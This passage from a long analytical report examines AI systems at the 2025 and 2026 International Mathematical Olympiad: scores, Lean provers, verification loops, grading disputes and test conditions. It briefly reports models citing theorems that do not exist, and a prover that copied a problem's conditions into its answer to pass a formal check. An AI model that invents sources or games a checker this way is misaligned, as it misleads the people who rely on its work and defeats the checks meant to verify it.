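On the left, the uncovered squares run down the diagonal, and the grid needs six tiles. On the full grid, this arrangement takes 4,048 tiles. On the right, the uncovered squares are spaced so that a large tile fits between them, and five tiles are enough. Chen gives the answer for the full grid as 2,112, which is 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. A solver must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. When Chen posted his notes on 20 July, they did not yet include the arrangement or the proof.

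Burnham said the problem needs abstraction, creativity and depth, and that no language model found even the right number. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he doubted he could solve it himself with months to think and a big hint. In his view, models do well when a problem breaks into many small steps, but combinatorics often needs a leap of insight.

According to Hsu, OpenAI's team used a lot of computing power on Problem 6, and the model finally returned "no answer" instead of inventing a proof. Wei described this as the model knowing what it doesn't know, and called it an early sign of progress. Brown said mathematicians' main complaint about earlier models was that they produced convincing wrong answers, which took a long time to check.

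The claim is plausible, as Burnham also thought, because language models are decent judges of olympiad proofs. But it concerns one extremely hard problem, and OpenAI didn't say how the system decided to give up. A separate checking step that threw out every failed attempt would have produced the same blank page. To assess the claim, outsiders would need to know how often the model submits wrong proofs on other problems and how often it gives up on ones it could have solved.

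### The score among the students

Most students did no better than the models on Problem 6. According to Willison, six of the 630 contestants solved it completely and 55 others got at least a point, so about nine in ten scored zero.

This helps to explain why 35 was the most common score. The models would have shared 27th place with the 46 students who scored 35. Scientific American reported that only 26 students, or 4%, did better, five of them with a perfect 42. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists three British gold medallists, all with the same marks as the models, seven on each of the first five problems and zero on the last.

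The large tie at 35 raised the share of contestants who won gold to 11.4%, compared with the usual 8% or so. (Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported 67 golds, but the IMO lists 72.) The models' score of 35 was outstanding, but it was also the lowest that could have earned gold.

### How the released models did

Publicly available models did much worse. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that began soon after the problems came out. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked the winner, using a marking scheme they had written to resemble the official one. The team did this four times per problem and averaged the marks.

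| Problem (MOHS) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5) | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 (20) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 (25) | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 (15) | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 (15) | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 (50) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total out of 42 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

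Bronze required 19 points, so none of them would have won a medal. GPT-5 came out after the contest, and Hsu said it did not include the IMO model's new capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well ahead of the other models available in July. Its marks show that how hard a problem is for humans poorly predicts a model's results. It averaged five points on the problem Chen rated 25 for difficulty and one point on the problem he rated 5.

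Even these scores depended on the tournament. One grader looked through some raw proofs and estimated that without selection the models would have scored under 10%, or about four points. The selection was also expensive, at around $200 for GPT-5's 24 final answers. Some of the failures were the kind Brown's mathematicians had complained about. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that don't exist when it couldn't find a proof, and Grok 4 frequently gave an answer with no argument.

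### Five problems with a released model

A few days after the announcements, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same five problems without any new training. They put the model in a loop in which it wrote a proof, checked it for errors and corrected them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can generate at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per request, and it nearly always used them all on its first attempt at an IMO problem. Most of those attempts were poor, so Huang and Yang asked the model to review and improve its work in a second request, which gave it up to 32,768 more tokens.

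The same model then acts as a verifier, with instructions to find faults but not fix them. It checks the proof line by line and sorts the faults it finds into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support. An optional step removes mistaken reports of faults. The model then revises the proof and sends it back to the verifier. Where it rejects a reported fault, it can rewrite the passage more clearly. The loop accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up.

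Five checks are much stricter than one. Suppose the verifier would miss a certain flaw three times in ten. If the checks were independent, it would miss the flaw five times in a row in about 0.2% of cases (0.3⁵). They aren't independent, because the same model writes and checks the proof and may miss the same flaw every time. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rate, but after long use they had the impression that it seldom missed a critical error and sometimes flagged steps that any mathematician would accept.

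Huang and Yang's first version gave the model two hints, to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They argued that such general advice only narrows the search. That seems to understate the help on Problem 1, where induction, meaning the repeated step from n dots per side to n − 1, is most of Chen's solution. But they later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still got correct proofs, though with more computation. The final version of the paper reports five solutions each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all without hints.

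None of the three solved Problem 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4,048 as the minimum number of tiles, but its proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The large tile C in the right-hand grid above is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third.

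Huang and Yang compare their result with the 13.3 points, or 31.6%, that Gemini 2.5 Pro got from MathArena. They report their own accuracy as 85.7%, although five problems out of six is 83.3%. The comparison also favors their loop, because MathArena fixed the number of attempts in advance and averaged the marks, whereas Huang and Yang ran the loop "some number of times" until it produced a correct solution. Burnham pointed out in August that nobody had pre-registered the test or verified it independently. Contamination is a smaller worry, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which both came out before the contest and had no web access during the test.

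The 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, provided better evidence. After Huang and Yang had published their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the contest's new problems. The loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human entrants. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. Much of the ability behind the July golds was therefore already available to anyone willing to pay to run a public model through many rounds of checking. OpenAI's and Google's models had gone further in one respect, by solving the five problems within the time limit and with a single submission for each.

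## Machine-checked proofs at the 2025 contest

Two companies answered the 2025 problems in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, took part at the IMO's invitation with its Seed-Prover system and received an official score of 30 points, enough for silver. Harmonic, which aims to build mathematical superintelligence, announced on 28 July that its system Aristotle had solved Problems 1 to 5, the same five that OpenAI's and Google's models solved.

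Daniel Selsam planned to solve IMO problems with strategies that people would write as Lean tactics. Aristotle and Seed-Prover instead use language models, which generate ideas in prose and then write them in Lean.

### Aristotle

Harmonic's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), describes the process. People translated each problem into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for a value, a language model with simple programming tools proposed one, and the Lean version included it. For every problem except the geometry one, Aristotle then went through these steps:

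1. Write a proof in prose.
2. Break it into lemmas, which are small intermediate results that build on one another and should each have a very short proof.
3. Translate the lemmas into Lean, and correct any that produce error messages.
4. Search for a Lean proof of each lemma, and then of the whole theorem.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, keep the lemmas that worked, write new ones and return to step 3.

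The search in step 4 resembles AlphaProof's, with a language model of more than 200 billion parameters suggesting the tactics. A tactic may split one goal into several, for example by treating even and odd numbers separately, and it succeeds only if Aristotle can prove them all. After picking the most promising tactic, the search therefore works on the hardest goal it produces, where the attempt is most likely to fail. It also tries to disprove goals to drop the false ones. Harmonic ran many copies of the process in parallel and retrained the model on its own attempts at the same problem.

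Aristotle's prose drafts did not have to be correct. One draft for Problem 4, which asks when a sequence can continue forever, mixed up a sequence that falls at some point with one that falls at every step. Aristotle corrected the mistake while translating the argument into Lean.

Some steps that are easy on paper were also hard in Lean. A typical solution to Problem 1 uses the fact that a straight line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a drawing but awkward to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle instead found an algebraic proof about permutations, which is about 96,000 characters long. In Meiburg's forum thread *Harmonic* (2025), Justin Asher, who builds AI tools for Lean, said the longest IMO solution in an existing collection had 47,000 characters. Joseph Myers replied that people had shortened those solutions and moved the reusable parts into Mathlib, so the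 comparison is a little unfair to Aristotle.

The mathematician Emily Riehl asked in the same thread how long the whole process had taken. Harmonic did not answer her there, so it is unclear whether Aristotle kept to the students' time limit.

### Seed-Prover

ByteDance's experts also translated the problems by hand, and another of its language models proposed the answers. According to the company's technical report, *Seed-Prover* (2025), the system writes a whole Lean proof at once, with the lemmas first, whereas Aristotle's search adds one step at a time. If Lean rejects the proof, Seed-Prover reads the error messages and revises it, up to 16 times. These revisions let it solve Problem 2 from the 2022 contest with the equivalent of at most 256 separate attempts, compared with 8,192 without them.

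On harder problems, Seed-Prover runs the same loop separately on each difficult lemma. In its most compute-intensive setting, it first proposes about 5,000 conjectures without trying to solve the problem itself. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for instance, it might conjecture that the function always increases or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove every conjecture, and after several days it has thousands of proven facts. It then selects a few hundred, favouring relevant ones that were hard to prove, and uses them in a new attempt at the problem.

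The table gives the official marks and the times that ByteDance's research team reported in *ByteDance Seed Prover Achieves Silver Medal Score in IMO 2025* (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

| Problem | Official marks | Time | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 days, then 4 more after the deadline | 4,000 lines |
| 2 | 7 | 2 seconds | None (separate geometry engine) |
| 3 | 7 | 3 days | 2,000 lines |
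| 4 | 7 | 3 days | 4,000 lines |
| 5 | 7 | Within a day | Length not given |
| 6 | 0 | Not solved | None |

ByteDance had to submit by 18 July, two days after the second exam paper. The technical report's abstract credits Seed-Prover with five problems, but it finished one of them, Problem 1, after the deadline. The 2 points were presumably for finding a correct construction without a proof, which would have been worth nothing if only Lean proofs counted. Only the geometry solution clearly came within the students' time limit.

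### What people still have to trust

Harmonic wrote in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that its proofs "did not require human checking since they were formally verified". This was too strong, because the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a calculation by compiling and running a program. Lean's kernel accepts the result without checking it, so a bug in the much larger compiler could cause Lean to accept a false proof.

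Myers argued that a proof like this needs manual review and therefore counts as an informal solution. Kim Morrison, a Mathlib contributor, reviewed the calculations, which were very simple, and thought they were correct. The one in Problem 3 checks that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. An error here is very unlikely, but a person still had to check the calculations. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, said the company could turn the tactic off with little loss of performance.

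Neither Harmonic nor ByteDance proved Problem 2 in Lean. Both used separate geometry engines similar to AlphaGeometry. Myers calls such proofs informal too, because they can depend on information read from the diagram. By his standard, only two of Aristotle's five solutions (Problems 1 and 5) were fully formal. The dispute over `native_decide` concerned Harmonic's proofs, not Seed-Prover's Lean proofs.

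Even a formal proof only proves the statement in the file, and a small mistake in translating the problem into Lean can change it. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, for example, and 2 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Experts make mistakes like these fairly often. For *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Lean experts re-examine two collections of competition problems that other experts had translated. They repaired about 15 errors in a set of 244 problems and about 20 in a set of 149.

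A prover can expose a false statement by disproving it. Aristotle did this with four exercises in a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. But if the Lean translation of a problem is too weak, the prover can prove it without exposing the mistake. In one 1962 IMO problem, students had to find every x that satisfies an inequality. The Lean version required only a proof that any such x lies in a certain range, not that every number in the range works.

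A written proof avoids these risks because the AI receives the same paper as the students, but marking it requires experts and a rule about which attempt counts. Before the contest, Kevin Buzzard said in Jiang's forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) that the AI should submit one solution per problem, since otherwise its developers could choose the best of a hundred.

Written proofs seem the better format for six exam problems, because the IMO already has experts who can mark them consistently. The case for Lean is stronger in research. In *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), Myers gives the example of an AI that claims to have solved an open problem with a ten-thousand-page proof, which nobody would want to search for a fatal mistake.

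### One exam for every system

Myers also worried that companies writing their own Lean statements would in effect sit different exams. In January 2025 he published *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, which proposed rules with examples, and urged all entrants in a given year to use the same version of each statement. Under his rules, a statement must cover everything students have to find or prove and reveal nothing they have to work out. It uses Mathlib's definitions for standard terms and separate definitions for terms introduced in the problem. The AI is not given comments explaining how the Lean version corresponds to the English one. He wanted the rules to be public well before a contest so that no entrant would benefit from already preferring the chosen style.

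The way a problem is written in Lean can affect how hard it is. Myers's version of Problem 1 uses lines in the plane, but a translator could also describe the problem using only whole numbers. Ralph Furman, a forum member, wondered on the second day of the contest whether the whole-number version would be easier to solve. Buzzard had warned that a team could privately try several versions until it found one its system could handle. There is no evidence that Harmonic or ByteDance did this, but outsiders could not rule it out.

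Both companies prepared their own Lean statements instead of using the ones Myers had posted. When he asked Harmonic why, Achim answered that there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean statements, and suggested that the IMO could organise this the following year. Myers replied that he believed the IMO had been ready to provide official statements. The chief coordinator had asked him about it at the start of the event, but a few days later word came that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English. Buzzard had emailed the organisers long before the contest to suggest an official translation, but got no reply.

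The companies were not solely to blame, since nobody had required participants to use a common version. But Myers's complaint about comparability is fair, because without a common version, Aristotle's and Seed-Prover's results can't be compared exactly, even on the same problem.

### Easy mode and hard mode

The Lean community says that a problem is in "easy mode" if its Lean statement already contains the answer. In "hard mode", which Myers prefers to call standard mode, the AI must find the answer as well. Problem 3 of 2025, for instance, asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c times n for any "bonza" function f. Here is a simple version of both modes:

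```
def Bonza (f : ℕ+ → ℕ+) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b : ℕ+, (b : ℕ) ^ (a : ℕ) ≡ (f b : ℕ) ^ (f a : ℕ) [MOD f a]

def Bounds : Set ℝ :=
  {c | ∀ f, Bonza f → ∀ n : ℕ+, (f n : ℝ) ≤ c * n}

-- Easy mode
theorem easy : IsLeast Bounds 4 := by
  sorry

-- Hard mode
def answer : ℝ := sorry

theorem hard : IsLeast Bounds answer := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a blank for the AI to fill in. In easy mode the constant is given as 4 and only the proof is blank, so the AI can look for a function that reaches 4n and concentrate on proving that none goes higher. In hard mode it must fill in both the constant and the proof.

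Myers asked whether Aristotle had worked in easy mode, where the prover is given the answer and only has to prove it. Achim said a separate system had proposed each answer and passed only that answer to the prover. The prover therefore worked in easy mode, but Harmonic's systems together had to find the answers, as ByteDance's did.

Liu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by testing an open-source prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, in three ways on the benchmarks miniF2F and PutnamBench, the second of which draws on the Putnam contest. The table shows how many problems it solved.

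| Setting | miniF2F (244 problems) | PutnamBench (660 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mode | 215 | 43 |
| Hard mode, prover fills both blanks | 57 | 23 |
| Hard mode, language model finds the answer first | 201 | 36 |

The prover did much better when it was given the answer, although part of the drop in the second row probably comes from its lack of training on problems with two blanks. But a language model could supply most of the answers, which made up most of the drop. This suggests that easy mode did not inflate the 2025 results much, provided the answers came from a model.

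A person still has to inspect the answers. When the prover had to supply both the answer and the proof, it sometimes copied the problem's conditions into the answer. Selsam had described this loophole in 2019, and Liu and colleagues had to remove such proofs by hand.

They also report that their language model found the right answer to 86% of the 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for one, while the full system formally proved only 19 of them, or about 6%. They conclude that formal proof is the bottleneck. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the language model did not have to prove anything.

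### The expectation of a formal gold

The Grand Challenge's organisers had expected the first gold to come from a formal system, but OpenAI announced its gold-level score nine days before Harmonic did. In his forum thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), Kunvar Thaman wrote that the organisers' assumption had "turned out to be weak". Another member suggested relaxing the challenge's Lean and open-source rules because IMO coordinators had confirmed Google's proofs. Thaman objected that nobody can waive agreed criteria after the event.

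Buzzard, a member of the original committee, said the challenge was absolutely meant to require proof assistants and open-source methods, because he wanted to promote both. Selsam had predicted in 2021 that the committee would accept a win in natural language, so the organisers seem to have disagreed about what they were testing. Eric Wieser, another Lean user, thought the forum was biased and that the wider public saw the Lean requirement as a strange restriction.

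Lean researchers also had to reconsider their approach. Jason Rute wrote in Asher's forum thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025) that a big selling point of Lean in 2024 had been that nothing else did well on the IMO, but that this was starting to change. Asher thought the result was a reason to give general-purpose models access to Lean rather than train models specially for it.

The expectation was off by only nine days, and Harmonic's result shows that the formal route could work, but the reasoning behind the expectation was less accurate. Selsam wanted formal proofs partly because he feared disputes over human marking, but by 2025 the IMO's coordinators were willing to mark an AI's work. He also doubted that language models could manage without a proof checker, but they did, and the formal systems themselves had come to depend on language models for ideas.

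### Faster provers, slower translation

Formal systems improved quickly after the contest. In December 2025, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a new version of Seed Prover had proved the first five IMO problems in 16.5 hours. Students have nine hours for both papers, and the problems had been public for five months. The 2025 Putnam, held that month, provided newer problems. Seed Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 in nine hours, according to Zheng's forum thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (2025). Axiom Math reports in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* that its system, which also uses Lean, solved eight by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days.

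The ability to state problems in Lean has improved more slowly. Myers's conventions list the 32 geometry problems set at the IMO from 2006 to 2025. He thought Mathlib had the definitions to state 14 of them cleanly, including Problem 2 of 2025, and that the other 18 needed new definitions. *LeanGeo* (2025) added a library of geometry theorems and a benchmark inside Lean, which also makes it easier to state problems that mix geometry with combinatorics. Research mathematics is further behind. Buzzard said in December 2025 that Mathlib could just about state the main result of his thesis from 30 years earlier, but not the main intermediate results in its proof.

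Automatic translation cannot yet reliably replace experts. *Euclean* (2026) describes a program that translates geometry problems into Lean and reports a test of Aristotle on 100 of the translations. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were apparently false or badly translated.

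## Disputes over grading, test conditions and announcement timing

OpenAI published its results on 19 July 2025, the evening when the students received their medals. Google followed on 21 July and Harmonic on 28 July, the day that the AI companies cooperating with the IMO had apparently agreed to wait for. Critics first complained about OpenAI's timing, and soon also about who had marked the proofs and how the models had worked. The later complaints matter more for the signpost because they cast doubt on whether AI had reached it.

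### From 16 to 28 July

Queensland, where the contest took place, is 17 hours ahead of California in July, so reports often give different days for the same event. American news outlets reported that the award ceremony was on "Friday night", but it took place on a Saturday in Australia.

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 16 July | Students sit the second paper; IMO representatives meet the cooperating AI companies |
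| Saturday 19 July, late afternoon in Queensland (around midnight on Friday in California) | Students receive their medals at the closing ceremony |
| Saturday 19 July, about 6pm in Queensland (1am in California) | OpenAI announces 35 points |
| Saturday 19 July, evening in Queensland | AI company staff ask IMO graders at the celebrations to mark proofs on laptops |
| Monday 21 July, morning in the US | Google announces 35 points |
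| Monday 28 July | Harmonic announces five solutions in Lean |

The meeting on 16 July is known only from Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, who said the companies agreed there to announce on 28 July or later. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, also reported that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July. He said Google had prepared for that date and moved its announcement forward because of OpenAI's. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, calls Samin OpenAI's chief technology officer, a post he has never held.

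Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a different account, which Willison quotes. Brown said that OpenAI had spoken to a member of the IMO's board before publishing, and that this person had asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. He said nobody had ever asked for a later date. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the board had originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

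People also circulated a screenshot of a message attributed to Joseph Myers, one of the two judges of Google's 2024 proofs. It gave his impression of the "general coordinator view", which was unfavourable to OpenAI. Myers did not publicly confirm that the message was genuine. It is better evidence of the coordinators' mood than of what anyone had asked OpenAI to do.

Brown and Samin could both be right if the organisers mentioned 28 July only to the companies at the meeting. Hassabis said the request covered every laboratory, which is harder to reconcile with Brown's account. Hassabis's account also differs from Samin's, since Google published a week before the agreed date and, he said, had permission to do so. Perhaps the board released Google from the date after OpenAI's post, or perhaps the real condition was verification and 28 July was only an estimate of how long that would take. The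 IMO did not respond to TechCrunch, whose report BusinessGhana (2025) republished.

Accounts also differ on why OpenAI missed the meeting. Samin quoted an unnamed person involved who expected that OpenAI could have joined if it had contacted the IMO in advance. Brown said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier about a contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working in natural language, and he said nobody had offered it a natural-language option. Brown's account is plausible, since the chief coordinator was still asking Myers about official Lean statements at the start of the event. Google was better informed because it had been working with the organisers since the previous year.

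According to Brown, OpenAI contacted the IMO about its result only after it knew the score. It seems to have honoured the one request it received without trying very hard to find out whether there were others. The late contact weakens the result as evidence, because a company that approaches the organisers only after reaching gold could have kept quiet about a failure. In 2023, Myers had argued that entrants should declare themselves in advance.

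Some of the people running the contest thought the main harm was to the students. *IMO 2025* (2025), written by a grader, puts the first announcement within an hour of the medals and argues that the students deserved the attention to themselves for much longer. Rival companies then hurried to publish, and the press wrote about the models. Brown said OpenAI had waited for the end of the ceremony to avoid taking attention from the students. But that delay made little difference to the next day's headlines, and Google's two-day wait was not much better by the grader's standard.

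### Official and private marks

OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists, who each marked every proof independently and finalised the scores once they all agreed. Thang Luong, who led Google's IMO project, thought this grading could not support a claim to a gold-level score. He told TechCrunch that the organisers have their own marking guideline and that no medal claim can be made without an evaluation based on it. The guideline is confidential, so OpenAI's graders could not have followed it. They also had no margin for error, because deducting a single point would have lowered the result to silver.

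Evan Chen, who coordinated Problem 3, describes on his vEnhance blog the mistakes some students made near the end of their solutions. A full solution had to include a function that grows as fast as the problem allows. Some students gave one that was correct except that f(2) was 8, which is impossible because f(2) must divide 2², or 4. Others made a small arithmetic error that put the limit on growth too low, or proved an important step only under an extra assumption. Chen later wished that the marking scheme had covered these cases. If OpenAI's model had made one of these mistakes, its three graders would have had to guess how many points to deduct.

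A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any scheme, however, and OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check. In the comments on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a reader who had gone through the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 expected both companies to get full marks on all three, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 was long and repetitive. Greg Burnham, reviewing the results for Epoch AI, counted all five solutions as correct. Luong was right about the procedure, but his objection would have changed the score only if somebody had found a mistake, and nobody seems to have found one.

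Some graders also questioned how official the AI entries' marks were. The coordinator's post describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. This marking skipped the usual consultation with team leaders and other coordinators. According to the post, no formal agreement or regulation governed the AI entries. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking one or two coordinators is very different from using a channel that the heads of problem-setting and coordination have endorsed.

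Neither post names the companies with the laptops. The description does not fit Google very well, since Google had arranged its marking in advance and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed its 35 points. ByteDance's official score included two points for an unfinished answer to Problem 1, so its markers must have had some way to award partial credit. Still, under the IMO's regulations, coordinators settle each score with the contestant's team leader. An AI has no team leader, so even careful marking by coordinators could only approximate that process.

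The IMO said less about the AI results than the companies' headlines suggested. *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, quotes the IMO's statement that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. The organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had been involved. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* treats the medals as unofficial and cites Dolinar's warning that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods. According to Particle News' *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at Math Olympiad prompting benchmarking debate*, Dolinar accepted that a correct proof is valid whoever wrote it but stressed that the contest is not a benchmark for AI.

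These warnings are compatible with his praise for Google. The official marks confirmed that the text coordinators received was a correct proof, which outside mathematicians could also check for themselves. Coordinators had no way to confirm that a model had written it alone, within four and a half hours and without tools. The public had to trust Google about those conditions, just as it had to trust OpenAI.

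Neither company had published its prompts, so outsiders could not rule out hints. A commenter on the coordinator's post said that for Problem 4, for example, any prompt containing the number 6 would amount to cheating. Every valid first term in that problem is a multiple of 6, so the number would give away part of the answer.

### Tao's seven changes to the exam

Terence Tao made the best-known argument about test conditions. He argued that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets and with how its developers report the results, though people are tempted to treat it as a single quantity that puts a task either within reach or out of reach. To illustrate, he imagined seven changes that a team leader might make to the students' exam. He stressed that he was not talking about any particular AI result, but each change has a rough counterpart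 among the systems of 2024 and 2025.

| Tao's change for students | Counterpart in AI tests |
|---|---|
| Several days per problem, or a machine that fits months of thinking into the normal time | AlphaProof and Seed-Prover took days; OpenAI and Google kept the time limit but did not disclose their computing power |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient format | People translated problems into Lean for AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover |
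| Calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | Three systems used Lean; Google's model had "access" to a collection of solutions |
| The six team members work together and share their dead ends | OpenAI's system had a multi-agent component; Deep Think combines parallel attempts |
| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student gets stuck | Google gave general hints; Huang and Yang at first suggested methods for two problems |
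| All six hand in solutions and the leader submits the best | MathArena's test chose one proof out of 32 |
| If no solution is good enough, the team withdraws and nobody hears about it | OpenAI did not enter, and contacted the IMO about its result after learning its score |

Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these changes. To illustrate the sixth, suppose each of six students has a 30% chance of solving any given problem. One student working alone would solve five particular problems about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If the leader can always recognise a correct proof, the team solves a given problem unless all six students fail, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. The team would then solve all five about 53% of the time, although no student was any better at mathematics. This assumes that the students fail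 independently. Copies of one model often fail in the same way, so they would gain less.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares how the same models scored on the 2026 problems in two harnesses, which are programs that prompt a model and manage its attempts. One was the coding agent from the model's own provider, and the other was AutoFyn. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to move it up a medal band. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. The change of harness made no difference on Problem 3, which none of the other models solved in any of 18 runs.

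Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI and students, unless the test follows a controlled method that the competing teams did not choose. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the developers had not disclosed before the contest. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, called for an arbiter from outside the AI companies to set the conditions publicly. It added that the exam varies too much from year to year to allow an exact comparison with the previous year's systems.

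These objections are valid, but they matter more for comparing systems than for the headline result. Most secondary-school students would still score close to zero with several days, five friends and a leader to choose the best script. Extra attempts help only someone who can sometimes find a proof. An AI can run many copies of itself at work as well as in an exam, so results obtained that way are part of what AI can achieve, though the cost matters too.

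Some of Tao's changes matter more than others in judging whether any AI could reach gold. The Grand Challenge allowed unlimited computing power, so its rules always permitted parallel attempts. Hints and reference material are more serious, because they could supply the idea that a problem is meant to test. Brown said that OpenAI's model had used no tools and had not retrieved documents during the exam, while Google left the role of its "curated corpus" unclear. Silent withdrawals would not invalidate a genuine gold, but they would make AI look more reliable than it was.

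### The procedure in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 contest in Shanghai set AI companies rules closer to those of an exam. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, described the conditions in a statement that AFP reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Nobody could intervene while a model was working. The companies sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking.

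The chip maker NVIDIA also took part officially. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, its researchers Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that their system received the organisers' own problem statements in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use. It worked under the students' limit of four and a half hours per paper, and official IMO graders marked every proof. The official grading answers Luong's complaint about private marking, and the common text means entrants no longer sit slightly different versions of the exam.

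Two separate sets of AI graders gave the proofs NVIDIA's system had at the deadline about 32 points, but the official graders gave them 30. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Both totals were above the 29 points needed for gold, but a similar error in 2025 would have left OpenAI short of gold. Moshkov and colleagues also let the search continue after the deadline, and it found a better attempt at Problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours. Independent mathematicians gave that attempt four points. Moshkov and colleagues left those points out of the official score because the search had run over time and the mathematicians had not seen the official marking scheme.

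NVIDIA also disclosed how much computing power it used, which the IMO had been unable to verify for AI systems the year before. The competition run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 533 GPUs running for the full nine hours of the contest. NVIDIA released the models, the code and the submitted proofs, so other laboratories can inspect the system, or rerun it if they can afford the computing power. The disclosure was voluntary, though, and a company could still enter a secret model.

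Several of Tao's changes also remained possible. NVIDIA's system began each problem with 384 attempts, could add 192 revisions in every later round, and submitted only the proof that its AI judges ranked highest. Its first attempts used eight prompts, each recommending a different general strategy, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples. The ban on human intervention prevented people from helping with a particular problem during the exam but allowed general advice written beforehand.

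In 2026, the companies waited a little longer before announcing their results. The IMO's *News* (2026) page reported the closing ceremony on 20 July, and *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) covered the first AI results on 22 July. The students therefore had about two days before the AI announcements, compared with an hour in 2025, but this was still much less than the wait Samin described.

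None of the IMO's news items from mid-May to 24 July 2026 covers the AI rules or results, so the public learned about both from the companies. In a 2025 post, the coordinator had complained that the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, while an AI company that does badly can choose not to mention it. The IMO is also a less independent arbiter than the grader had wanted, because OpenAI was by then a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association, according to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026). There is no evidence that sponsorship influenced any marks.

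Private tests continued alongside the official one. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four models and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored 42, but AFP's report of this does not name any graders. The AutoFyn researchers were more careful, using a written standard that gives seven points only for a complete argument and zero if any essential step lacks a proof. They had each proof audited by a different AI model from the one that wrote it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Their strict rule avoids relying on the confidential marking scheme, but it rules out most partial credit, which earned NVIDIA's system the two points that raised it from 28 to gold.

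## How the bet and the platform questions were resolved

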